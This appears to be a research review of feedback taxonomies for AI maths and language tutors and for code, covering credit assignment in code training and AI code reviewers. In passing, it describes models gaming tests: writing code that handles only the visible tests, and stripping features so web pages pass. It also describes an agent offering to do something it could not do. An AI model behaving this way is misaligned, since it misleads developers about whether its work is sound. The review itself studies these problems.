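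The researchers collected replies from seven language models and from human tutors to 192 maths conversations that ended in a mistake or confusion. The table shows how often the replies of two models and two groups of humans met the researchers' standard.

| Share of replies that... | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B | Expert tutors | Novice tutors (60 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise the mistake | 94% | 94% | 76% | 43% |
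| don't reveal the answer | 53% | 81% | 91% | 80% |
| give correct, relevant guidance | 76% | 77% | 67% | 12% |
| make the next step clear | 46% | 74% | 76% | 2% |

GPT-4 tied for first at spotting mistakes but revealed the answer more often than any other tutor. Maurya and colleagues call it a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. The type of problem also affects how often a tutor reveals the answer, since it is hard to give a hint about 5 times 6 without doing so. GPT-4 gave away the answer in 74% of the conversations with younger pupils, which mostly involved one-step arithmetic, but in 34% of those about longer problems.

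Withholding the answer isn't enough for good tutoring. The novices rarely revealed the answer, but they often wrote little more than "this is a good try".

Developers can build the reversal into training. For *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) had GPT-5 write a good reply to each of 5,878 incorrect solutions. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, yielding 29,390 preference pairs. Each version was made worse in one respect: factual accuracy, recognising the mistake, addressing the pupil's misconception, withholding the final answer, or clarity. The researchers halved the weight of the clarity pairs because the "unclear" versions were often paraphrases that would have taught just as well.

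Training on tutoring data generally made the models' replies more accurate. For the main automatic evaluation, Petukhova and colleagues used four scores from *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a toolkit for scoring tutors' replies. None of the four measures whether a reply gives away the answer, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the trained models did this less often.

### Eight questions about one reply

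Maurya and colleagues built their taxonomy for one task, responding to a pupil's mistake in maths. They released it with MRBench, a set of 1,596 labelled replies to the 192 conversations. It asks eight questions about each reply:

| Dimension | Question | Desired label | Earlier schemes that had it, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the tutor recognise a mistake? | Yes | 3 |
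| Mistake location | Does the tutor point to where it is? | Yes | 1 |
| Revealing the answer | Does the tutor give the final answer, right or wrong? | No | 1 |
| Providing guidance | Is there correct and relevant help, such as a hint? | Yes | 2 |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the pupil should do next? | Yes | 1 |
| Coherence | Does the reply fit what the pupil has said? | Yes | 1 |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | 2 |
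| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes | 2 |

The eight dimensions come from four schemes published between 2022 and 2024, none of which had more than four of them. The researchers matched categories with different names. For example, "equitable tutoring" in one scheme became "revealing the answer", and "targetedness" in another became "mistake location". They then tied each dimension to a principle from research on learning, and dropped other candidates such as grammar and empathy.

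The researchers' check that their taxonomy was complete was weak. Four annotators labelled the replies in eight conversations, and none of them thought a dimension was missing or redundant. All four had postgraduate degrees in computer science. The researchers didn't require teaching experience because they reasoned that the annotators could judge replies as a pupil would. Nobody collected free comments from teachers or pupils and tried to sort them into these dimensions, so the taxonomy's coverage is unknown.

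The annotators did apply the labels fairly consistently. Kappa was 0.65 in the pilot and 0.71 on a later sample of 40 conversations.

Each label applies to a single reply, so a tutor who gives six good hints in a row to a pupil who needs an explanation could earn full marks for every reply. The researchers acknowledge that learning usually shows only after a conversation ends, and that their scheme doesn't measure it.

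### Can a model apply the labels?

The BEA 2025 shared task, a public competition, used four of the eight dimensions: mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. More than 50 teams built systems to predict the human labels, which were "Yes", "To some extent" or "No". *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.65 between annotators and 0.64 for the six organisers.

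They ranked the systems by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. A system that always chose the most common label would score between 0.22 and 0.28.

| Dimension | Best macro F1, three labels | Best macro F1 with "To some extent" counted as "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistake location | 0.60 | 0.84 |
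| Providing guidance | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Actionability | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Much of the difficulty comes from the middle label, "To some extent". Annotators had given that label to three of the four replies that no team labelled correctly. Guidance was the hardest dimension even with only two labels, perhaps because there are so many ways to help.

The competition had no separate track for whether a tutor reveals the answer. The organisers' description of guidance says that a tutor ideally shouldn't reveal it immediately, but developers can easily leave this condition out. Hikal, Basem and colleagues (2025, *MSA at BEA 2025 Shared Task*) won the guidance track with a model whose instructions mention helpful, relevant and correct guidance but not giving away the answer. By that standard, "It's 30, because six fives make 30" could pass as a good explanation. A rating for actionability might show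 the problem, since the reply leaves the pupil nothing to do. But a developer who uses only these four dimensions could miss whether the tutor reveals the answer, the category that most clearly separates tutoring from question answering.

The four questions also assume that the pupil has made a mistake. In the conversation that teams found hardest, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 sweets and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The pupil works out 6, 9 and 3, then objects that these numbers aren't the same. GPT-4 reasonably replied that the numbers were correct, and annotators gave the reply "No" on all four dimensions. Kochmar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's ambiguous wording.

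General-purpose critic models did much worse. Maurya and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate other models' text, to score replies on all eight dimensions. Its scores mostly correlated negatively with the human labels. The exception was human-likeness, the least educational of the eight, where the correlations were positive but no higher than 0.18.

Some of the negative correlations may come from the prompt, which scored "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 3. A model that treated higher numbers as better would have scored most dimensions backwards. Even with the signs flipped, Prometheus 2 wouldn't be a good judge, because no correlation for GPT-4's replies was further from zero than 0.21. The researchers tried only one prompt and one other judge, a small Llama model that did no better, so these results are poor evidence about what current models can do.

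### From maths to science and English

Two later projects cover other subjects. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) adapts the eight dimensions to maths, physics and chemistry to test whether AI tutors treat pupils differently according to their background. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 13 new labels for one-to-one conversation practice with learners of English. It starts from research on feedback and language teaching and doesn't present any of its labels as taken from MRBench, so the matches in the last column come only from comparing the two sets of labels.

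| MRBench dimension | Maths, physics and chemistry | Nearest labels for English conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Merged with location | Verification; error flagging |
| Mistake location | Merged with identification | Error flagging; explaining a specific error |
| Revealing the answer | Kept | Correct response, as a legitimate strategy |
| Providing guidance | Narrowed to breaking the problem into steps | Hint; guided revision |
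| Actionability | Kept | Try again; prompt |
| Coherence | Dropped as redundant | None |
| Tutor tone | Narrowed to the tone of corrections | Encouragement and social talk |
| Human-likeness | Dropped because AI judges rate it unreliably | None |

The move to science needed only modest changes. Zhao and colleagues also added a "not applicable" option to two dimensions for when the pupil hasn't made a mistake, which might have helped with the desserts example.

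A category can still matter more in one subject than another. The researchers told the tutors about a simulated pupil's gender, first language, immigration background or family income, and measured how much each aspect of tutoring changed. Their effect size ranges from 0 to 1 in absolute value, and they treat 0.10 as large enough to matter. The tone of corrections hardly changed in maths (0.02 to 0.07, depending on the tutor) but changed noticeably in chemistry (0.10 to 0.17) and physics (0.13 to 0.29). A team that tested only maths could have dropped tone as uninformative.

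English conversation needed a bigger change. When a learner asks what "flying colours" means, the tutor should explain it. When a learner writes "carears", a teacher may decide to reply "It's careers!" rather than interrupt the conversation for a spelling exercise. The right strategy depends on what the learner did and on the context, including the learner's level and how much help the tutor has already given. The 13 labels therefore describe what the tutor did, not whether it was right. A second set records whether the learner asked a question, attempted an answer or did something else, and whether an attempt needs repair.

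This is a sensible way to handle a category that is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Giving the answer can stay on the list, with a separate step to judge whether the tutor should have given it. That judgement is harder to make consistently, but always counting the category as good, or always as bad, would be wrong for many English lessons.

Yang and colleagues used the labels to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model first imitated real teachers' replies. Then an AI judge, which could see the human teacher's reply and its labels, rewarded suitable strategies and penalised over-helping. On 78 test conversations, the share of replies the judge flagged for giving away too much fell from 35% to 3%. GPT-5.5 scored highest for accuracy about English, but the judge flagged 27% of its replies for the same fault, so newer models can over-help too. The judge also rated more of GPT-5.5's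 replies acceptable overall than any other model's, which suggests it didn't always treat extra help as a serious fault.

The same AI judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, so we would expect some improvement. Ratings from 50 learners who didn't know which tutor they were using are better evidence. The learners gave the trained model an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the original 5.15.

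Its score on MRBench also rose from 0.743 to 0.880, although the training data came from English lessons. Some tutoring skills apparently transfer between subjects. This doesn't show that the labels themselves transfer, because training also rewarded general qualities such as coherence and leaving work to the learner.

### Feedback on pupils' writing

Feedback on written work needs yet another set of categories. *FEANEL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 8,676 corrections to school pupils' English essays into 29 types of error, based mainly on parts of speech. These categories describe the pupil's mistakes, whereas MRBench's describe the tutor's reply. A developer can use MRBench's "mistake identification" category to see whether the tutor noticed an error, but not whether the error was in a verb or a preposition.

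Ye and colleagues warn that their categories and severity scale may not transfer to other languages or educational standards. This is a caution rather than a finding, but the part about languages is hard to doubt, because a category for subject-verb agreement is useless in a language whose verbs don't change with the subject.

Much of what teachers write on essays is about things other than errors. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older educational taxonomy for comments on essays from three university courses. The adapted taxonomy has seven types: task requirements, concepts, elaboration, clarification, mistakes, praise and "Other".

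In the composition course, only 11% of the teacher's comments on first drafts were about mistakes. Another 29% were about the requirements of the assignment, 27% were praise and 24% asked for more detail. On final drafts, 85% of the comments were praise. "Other" never exceeded about 1%, so the categories covered nearly all the comments, although "concepts" was almost as rare as "other". A taxonomy whose first question is whether the tutor found the mistake would be of little use for classifying most of these comments.

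The six models in the study gave almost no praise on any draft. A list of faults wouldn't capture this unless it included a lack of encouragement. But these figures come from one teacher, and the study doesn't show that the teacher's mix of comments produced better essays.

### What high agreement costs

Annotators can agree very closely on tutoring categories. In Zhao and colleagues' study, three annotators labelled 180 tutor replies on five dimensions, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.81 and 1.00. The three psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health had a reliability of at most 0.30 on a different measure, and annotators of document-based answers barely agreed on reasons.

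Reaching this agreement took four calibration workshops, for which all three annotators labelled the same pilot examples separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the written definitions. They then froze the definitions and labelled the 180 replies without further discussion, so they did not negotiate the final labels. Almousa and colleagues needed a similar effort to reach a kappa of 0.774 for their types of essay feedback. Before the main annotation began, two people each labelled 50 comments in each of four rounds, producing 400 labels in total.

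Simpler labels probably helped too. Zhao and colleagues replaced the three-point scale with yes or no, which removed the middle label that had caused so much trouble in the BEA competition. They also stopped distinguishing between noticing a mistake and locating it. An AI judge using the new definitions agreed with the annotators at between 0.79 and 1.00, far better than Prometheus 2. But the judge, the definitions and the number of labels had all changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the simpler labels alone.

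The annotators were also researchers in AI for education who had helped refine the definitions, so a new team with only the written rubric might agree less. Having helped with the definitions may matter less for categories with clear cues in the text. English teachers who had not helped build the list of 29 types of writing error, and had no special training in it, still chose the reference category for 77% to 80% of errors.

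## What does feedback on code attach to, if not a span of text?

Feedback on code can attach to a line, a function, a failing test, a requirement or a whole change, and each suits different faults. Spans work well for a fault in one place, such as a badly chosen name, but poorly for a missing check or an inconsistency between two files. CH-Wang and colleagues were therefore partly right to doubt that feedback on code should attach to spans. Their method of rewriting one disliked span at a time would also break some ordinary programs.

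### One function, three faults

Code runs, so a small mistake that a reader of prose would barely notice can stop a program. Parts of a program also depend on other parts far from them, often in different files, and many faults are things the programmer left out. The short Python function below withdraws money from a bank account, and a second file calls it.

```python
# accounts.py: all amounts are in pounds
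def withdraw(account, x):
    account.balance = account.balance - x
    return account.balance

# cash_machine.py: the customer has asked for £50
withdraw(account, 5000)
```

Suppose a function for withdrawing money never checks the balance, so someone with £30 can withdraw £50 and end up at −£20. Every line that is there is correct, so a reviewer has no faulty text to highlight. She could mark the subtraction, but a model told to fix that span might alter a line that works. Translation researchers dealt with missing words by adding a special tag, and a reviewer could leave a comment between two lines. But a translator can see from the original sentence what is missing and roughly where it belongs, whereas the balance check could go in this function, in the cash machine's code or in both.

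The cash machine has a different problem. It sends amounts in pence, but `withdraw` expects pounds, so a customer who asks for £50 loses £5,000. The wrong number first appears in `withdraw`, although the code there is correct. A developer could fix the mismatch by changing either file, provided that every other caller used the same unit. A span in one file can show where someone noticed the problem, but not the mismatch between the two files.

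The name `x` should be something like `amount`. A reviewer can mark `x` and write "unclear name", so a span of text is enough for this comment.

The place where a program fails can also be misleading. Suppose a developer adds the missing check, so that the function stops with an error if `x` is more than the balance. A customer with £200 then asks for £50, and the program stops at the new check because `x` is 5,000 (in pence) and the balance is 200 (in pounds). The error message points to the check, but the bug is elsewhere.

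### Choosing an anchor

The table applies eight possible anchors to this example. The entries are reasoned from the example, not measured on real comments.

| Anchor | What a reviewer can express | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Line | A wrong operator or an unclear name | Missing code; a rule that several files must share |
| Changed block (neighbouring lines added or deleted together) | "This edit wasn't needed" | Code that should have changed but didn't |
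| Function | "This never checks the balance" | Which line to change; faults in the function's callers |
| Failing test | An exact case, such as £50 withdrawn from £30 | The cause; anything that nobody tested |
| Execution trace (a record of what ran, with what values) | That `withdraw` received 5,000, and from which file | Code that never ran or doesn't exist |
| Requirement | "Nobody may withdraw more than they have" | Where the program breaks the rule |
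| Whole change | "This solves the wrong problem" | Which part to repair |
| Step in an agent's work | "It edited the function before reading the callers" | Faults that no single step caused |

Feedback about the missing check attaches most naturally to the requirement, because the requirement exists even though the code does not. A failing test then lets a machine check the requirement. For the mix-up over pence, a trace is more useful because it shows the number arriving from the other file, though a person still has to recognise that 5,000 is wrong.

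The choice of anchor also affects measured agreement. Two reviewers might both object to the missing check, one commenting on the function and the other on the subtraction. They agree about the fault, but a kappa computed line by line would count them as disagreeing. A team testing a taxonomy on code would do better to compare the categories first and the locations separately.

### Why fixing one span at a time can break a program

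In the left-to-right method for prose, each rewrite counts as better than the version before it. Suppose a reviewer dislikes the name `x` in both the function's first line and the subtraction. The original program, a⁰, runs. The first step renames the parameter to `amount` but leaves `x` in the subtraction, so a¹ crashes when called. The second step renames `x` in the subtraction too, and a² runs.

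The second preference pair (a² over a¹) is fine, but the first (a¹ over a⁰) teaches the model to prefer a broken program to a working one. Standard direct preference optimization would train on that first pair by reducing

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(a¹)/π₀(a¹)) − log(π(a⁰)/π₀(a⁰))])

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a version, π₀ is the probability from the model it started as, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the pairs count. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a¹ runs.

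A sensible rewriter might rename everything at once, and the prompt lets it edit beyond the marked span to keep the text coherent. However, CH-Wang and colleagues discard sequences in which a step makes several edits or changes separate places, so their check could reject the correct repair and keep the broken one. They acknowledge that even in prose, intermediate versions may be worse, because half-revised text can be inconsistent in style or aims. But a half-revised answer is usually still readable, while a half-renamed function doesn't work. This failure on code is inferred from the method's rules, not observed.

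One remedy is to treat edits that depend on one another as a single step. This is easy for a rename, because editing tools can find every use of a name. It is harder for a change of units. If a developer switches `withdraw` to pence but forgets one caller that still uses pounds, a customer who asks for £50 has 50p taken from the account, and the program runs without an error.

Another remedy is to keep only the versions that pass the tests and pair those. In the renaming example, a¹ drops out and a² is preferred to a⁰. Skipping the intermediate versions may do little harm, since full rewrites did about as well as stepwise edits even in prose. But this filter can't catch errors that the tests miss, so the half-finished change to pence would pass if no test covered the forgotten caller.

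### Training on written comments

An early method for learning from comments on code relies on a test filter of this kind. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had people comment on whole programs, with no spans. In their example, a function should add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but it adds up the three smallest numbers whatever their sign. The reviewer explains that the code "needs to disregard negatives and 0", and the repair adds a line that removes them. As with the balance check, the fault is an omission, and the reviewer could describe it without marking a span.

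The researchers trained one model to repair programs using people's comments, and it produced at least one passing repair for 61% of 128 tasks. They then trained the original model on 78 of these repairs, and its first-try success rate on 100 other tasks rose from 26% to 36%. Training on repairs written by people gave 33%, and training on the benchmark's official solutions gave 22%. The model dates from 2022 and the tasks were easy, so the success rates are now only of historical interest.

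Chen and colleagues also ran a control that is missing from the work on document-based answers. They gave the untrained model either the right comment or a comment on a different program. With ten tries, it repaired 13.8% of the programs with the right comment and 4.0% with the wrong one. The content of the comments clearly helped, but this doesn't show whether a short category would have helped as much. Writing a comment and repairing the program took 27 minutes on average, compared with under eight minutes to annotate two document-based answers.

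Repairs failed more often when a comment covered several bugs. This complicates the advice to group edits, because a model fixing several bugs at once is likely to miss something. The best unit of feedback is probably a single fault and all the edits needed to fix it, even if they are in different places.

Newer methods don't need a separate repair model. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show a model its failed attempt along with the error message or a judge's comment. This feedback improves the model's predictions about what to write next, and they train it to make the same predictions without the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method that trains a model to write on its first attempt what it would otherwise write only after a critique.

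These methods turn one comment into a signal for every token, or word-piece, in the program, but the signal may still be in the wrong place. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) warns that learning token by token can miss the delayed consequences of early decisions. For example, the decision to count in pence looks harmless on the line where the model makes it but causes problems later in another file.

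### Finding the faulty code automatically

Most training on code uses tests instead of human comments. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a program, receives a reward that depends on the test results, and becomes more or less likely to write that program again. When the whole program receives a single reward, every line gets equal credit or blame. Researchers have tried several ways to direct the reward to the parts of the program that caused the result.

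The simplest way to attach feedback to code is to penalise the line where the program crashed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, sorted Python errors by hand into three groups. An undefined name or a bad list index counts against one line, while a timeout counts against the whole program. A few errors, such as wrong indentation, carry no extra penalty because their cause is hard to locate.

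A program that runs but gives wrong answers has no crash to locate, so RLTF gives the whole program a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × the share of tests passed. If the missing balance check makes `withdraw` fail one test in four, the reward is 0.675, applied to every line. After training, fewer of the model's programs crashed, but more ran and gave wrong answers, partly because fixing a crash often revealed another mistake. Liu and colleagues conclude that semantic errors remain harder to fix. They also warn that their error categories would be difficult to transfer to other programming languages.

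*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ignores code that never ran during the tests. In one of its examples, a test input reached only 75% of the program, so the result gave no information about the other 25%. This avoids blaming some code unfairly, but it doesn't help with `withdraw`, where every line runs and the problem is a missing line.

Comparing a program with a correct one can show where something is missing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, took pairs of right and wrong programs that began and ended alike, and treated the part in between as the error-prone point. For `withdraw`, the correct version would have the balance check there and the wrong one would have nothing. When a model continued from the correct middle, it finished with a working program 90% of the time, compared with 3% from the wrong one. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers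 chose middles that separated good programs from bad. They then gave the middle double weight in preference training and ignored the ending of the wrong program. A fivefold weight made one model worse than it had been before training.

Feedback can also come from comparing two programs as they run. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run the model's program and a correct reference program on the same failing test. A second model finds where the two programs' values first differ, and the reward or penalty is applied only to the code at that point. If the test withdraws £50 from an account holding £30, the reference program rejects the withdrawal and the model's program subtracts the money, so the error is attributed to the subtraction. A human reviewer would find that explanation wrong, because the error is the missing balance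 check, but it makes some sense as a training signal because the model wrote the subtraction where the check should have been.

Their results support choosing carefully which code receives the signal. Most of the benefit disappeared when they targeted random code or a later difference, or when they used a small model to find the difference. With the small model, scores on two sets of Python problems were 78.9% and 66.1%, no better than the 79.0% and 67.4% from spreading the reward evenly. However, only their method put extra guidance about the expected solution in the prompt, which could explain part of its advantage.

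Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, worked on repairing bugs in real projects. When a repair fails a test, they follow the stack trace (a list of the function calls in progress at the failure) and blame any edited lines on that path. If the repair had changed the cash machine's call to `withdraw`, this method could find that call. But when a repair passes, they count every edited line as good, even those that did nothing useful.

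The table shows how much each method gained from locating the signal. The models and tests differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Method | Where the signal goes | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTF, by Liu and colleagues | The line that caused the error | APPS, solved on first try | 1.37% | 1.41% |
| StepCoder, by Dou and colleagues | Code that ran | APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS | 35.5% | 36.1% |
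| Focused-DPO, by Zhang and colleagues | The part where right and wrong programs differ | HumanEval+, short Python problems | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| First difference, by Kumar and colleagues | Code where the values first differ | HumanEval, the same problems with fewer tests | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| BoostAPR, by Li and colleagues | Edited lines that seem to matter | SWE-bench Verified, 500 real Python bugs | 38.3% | 40.7% |

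Every method helped, but by a few points at most. In BoostAPR, line-by-line credit added 2.4 points after rewarding whole repairs had raised the score by about 15. The location of a fault seems useful alongside the test result, but not as a replacement for it.

Li and colleagues also compared different units of credit directly, with the same model and training data:

| Unit that receives credit | Python bugs fixed | Java bugs fixed |
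|---|---|---|
| Every token equally | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| Changed block, or "hunk" | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Statement | 40.3% | 22.1% |
| Run of edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

For Python, the difference between statements and lines is about two bugs in 500 and could easily be chance. Lines have a clearer advantage on Java, even though the model trained only on Python bugs. This is probably because finding statements takes a separate parser for each language, while all languages have lines. Lines therefore seem to transfer between programming languages better than RLTF's hand-sorted error types.

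None of these methods can reliably assign blame to missing code. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by locating successes. A program interacts with web pages and small games that a model has written, and the researchers record which functions run when an action works. A function that is d calls away from the innermost one gets credit γᵈ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, a successful withdrawal would give full credit to `withdraw` and half to the function that called it. This protects working code from blame when the rest of the page is bad, but it doesn't tell the model what to add.

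All of these signals came from running programs, not from people's comments. They show that a machine can usefully locate some faults, but not where a reviewer would want to attach a complaint.

### What passing tests leaves out

Renaming `x` to `amount` changes no test result, so training only on tests does not reward it. Zhang and colleagues considered only correctness when identifying error-prone points, and left efficiency, readability and security to future work. *FALCON* (2024) describes an early attempt to fill this gap, in which an AI judge scores a program's style and complexity and the scores become part of the reward. This brings back the problem of direction, because a style required in one project may be a fault in another.

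Tests can also miss wrong behaviour. If every test of `withdraw` takes out less than the balance, code that lacks the balance check passes them all. A model that can see the tests may write code that handles only those cases. Liu and colleagues note that one popular set of problems sometimes encourages this.

Training for function alone can make other qualities worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for pages that worked, it learned to simplify the design and leave out features, which made it easier for the remaining actions to pass. The pages scored higher but looked worse, so they had to subtract points whenever a page looked clearly worse than a reference page from a capable model. This fix may not work for code that is correct but hard to maintain, because readability is harder to compare than appearance.

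A stricter standard is whether a project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, would merge the change. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code by this standard. The decision to merge can depend on names, unnecessary edits and how well the change fits the rest of the project, as well as whether it works. But it is a single yes or no on the whole change, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

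Developers already give feedback both on whole fixes and on individual edits within them. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they knew. The researchers judged success by asking whether each developer was satisfied enough to submit the fix to the project. The agent's interface let developers reject part of a change. In one example, a developer noticed that the agent had wrongly altered a function call, rejected that edit and went on to review the other five. Logging such rejections would provide feedback on changed blocks with little extra effort, but would not record the developers' reasons.

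This kind of review doesn't scale to the largest jobs. Agents now rewrite programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, and at ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 800 hours just to read 300,000 lines once. Reviewers will presumably have to read samples and attach most of their feedback to requirements, tests and the agent's decisions. This may work better for faults that recur. A reviewer who finds a function mixing pounds and pence could mark the line, but a comment on the rule ("store all money in pence") would apply to every function that handles money, including those she never reads.

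## Do existing taxonomies work on programming assistants and coding agents?

Existing taxonomies fit programming fairly well, but they tend to miss complaints about how an agent behaves rather than what it writes. In the most direct test, researchers used criteria learned from general chats with Bing to judge a debugging assistant. These criteria identified good conversations better than chance, and better than criteria the same method learned from debugging conversations. Other researchers have applied categories from human code review to AI reviewers, and categories from chats in code editors to a command-line agent.

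### From Bing to a debugging assistant

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR, a method for estimating whether a chatbot's users are satisfied. A language model reads conversations that users rated up or down and extracts likely reasons for each rating. It then summarises those reasons in batches, revising a short list of criteria with each batch. The finished list is a rubric for scoring new conversations. The researchers made one for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot.

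In *RUBICON*, Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) tested that rubric on 100 real conversations in which C# programmers asked an assistant for help with an error. Two of the researchers labelled each conversation good or bad, depending on whether the assistant gave the programmer concrete help. The team used half the conversations to learn new rubrics and the other half for testing.

Each rubric had ten positive criteria and ten negative ones. GPT-4 rated how well each criterion described a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 10:

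score = sum of the ten positive ratings − sum of the ten negative ratings

The researchers compared four rubrics. The first was the original from Bing. The second was a version of it in which an experienced engineer had replaced seven criteria that didn't suit debugging. They made the third by running SPUR on the debugging conversations, and the fourth with their own method, RUBICON.

RUBICON gives the model more guidance than SPUR does. Its instructions describe a debugging assistant's tasks, such as investigating the bug and offering a solution, and explain Grice's maxims of conversation. SPUR revises one short list of criteria, while RUBICON generates a large pool and selects from it by repeatedly adding whichever criterion best helps to separate good training conversations from bad ones.

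| Rubric | Average score gap between good and bad conversations | Share of conversations classified with over 90% precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, original | 11.0 | 58% | 70% |
| Bing, seven criteria replaced | 11.3 | 64% | 76% |
| SPUR, relearned on debugging | 3.0 | 28% | 58% |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% |
| RUBICON without Grice's maxims | 23.7 | 72% | 64% |
| RUBICON without debugging instructions | 17.9 | 66% | 52% |
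| RUBICON without either | 15.7 | 62% | 50% |

RUBICON's headline result is a score gap nine times larger than that of the relearned SPUR rubric. Its gap was only about two and a half times that of the original Bing rubric, and its overall accuracy was no better than that of the rubric the engineer had adapted by hand.

Domain knowledge explains only part of the ninefold difference. Without the debugging instructions or the maxims, the gap was still 15.7, so about half of the improvement over SPUR came from the new way of generating and choosing criteria. The debugging instructions added 8.0 points without the maxims and 9.5 with them, or between a third and two-fifths of the improvement. SPUR had learned from the same debugging conversations, so this gain came from telling the model what debugging involves rather than from showing it examples.

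A large score gap doesn't guarantee good classification either. Without the debugging instructions, RUBICON had a larger gap than the original Bing rubric, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its cut-off was so low that it classified 49 of the 50 test conversations as good.

The original Bing rubric's 70% accuracy is decent evidence of partial transfer. The rubric learned on the new task did worse, probably because 50 training conversations were too few for SPUR. Replacing the seven unsuitable criteria led to only three more correct classifications, which could be chance. These are 2024 results from GPT-4, and a current model might learn better criteria from the same conversations.

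Specific criteria also give developers a better idea of what to fix. "Does not help the user" and "does not provide new or specific debugging guidance" could describe the same conversation, but the second is more useful to a developer. Biyani and colleagues also asked the model to consider how the user had helped or hindered the conversation. In one case, a user linked to a file that the assistant couldn't open, and the assistant's builders concluded that users needed a better way to supply files. The builders might not have learned this from a list of faults in the assistant's replies.

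### Applying a code-review taxonomy to AI reviewers

In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird sorted the results of human code review into nine types: code improvement, defect detection, external impact, knowledge transfer, testing, understanding, social comments, no feedback and miscellaneous. "Understanding" covers questions about why the code's author did something, and "external impact" covers effects on the wider system.

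*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) applied these types to 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. AI agents started 56% of the conversations and people the rest. GPT-4.1-mini assigned one type to the opening comment of each conversation. On a sample of 383 comments, its labels agreed closely with those of the study's first author (kappa = 0.85), but this doesn't show how well two people would agree with each other.

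More than 95% of the agents' comments were about code improvement or defects. Human reviewers also commented most on code improvement (49% to 55%), but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions aimed at understanding it. That share fell to 17% when an agent had written the code. Reviewers of agents' code were also more likely to give an instruction without a question or an explanation of what was wrong (33% against 12%).

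Some comments included replacement code that the author could accept directly. The table shows how Zhong and colleagues classified these suggestions and how often developers adopted them.

| Type | Suggestions by people | Adopted | Suggestions by agents | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defect detection | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| Knowledge transfer | 2,038 | 75.8% | – | – |
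| Understanding | 1,354 | 51.0% | – | – |
| Testing | – | – | 833 | 7.6% |
| External impact | – | – | 658 | 6.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 1,499 | 1.2% | – | – |

If "miscellaneous" counts as "Other", the old taxonomy covered 94% of people's suggestions and 100% of agents'. It transfers to AI reviewers very well by this measure, but its labels do little to distinguish the agents' suggestions, because 98% of them fall into just two types. The researchers had to borrow finer categories from another taxonomy, such as documentation problems and logical errors, to describe what the agents commented on.

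The distribution of comment types also depends on the agent. Code improvement was the most common type for six of the seven agents compared, but 99% of comments from Cursor were about defects. A category that seems unnecessary for one agent could therefore cover almost all the comments from another.

Suggestions of the same type can also differ greatly in value. Developers adopted more than half of the defect suggestions made by people but only a sixth of those made by agents. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, since a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague. Still, a team training a model on review comments would be unwise to treat all comments labelled "defect detection" as equally reliable.

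One conversation in the study includes a complaint that fits none of the nine types well, because it is about the agent's conduct and not its code. A reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request (a proposed change that others review before it joins the project). The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer complained that it should have mentioned this before offering. The researchers' figures wouldn't include this complaint anyway, because it came late in the conversation and they classified only opening comments.

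### How developers answer AI reviewers

Developers' replies to AI reviewers are closer to the feedback that CH-Wang and colleagues studied, because a person is criticising something a model wrote. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. These rates are much higher than the adoption rates above because developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

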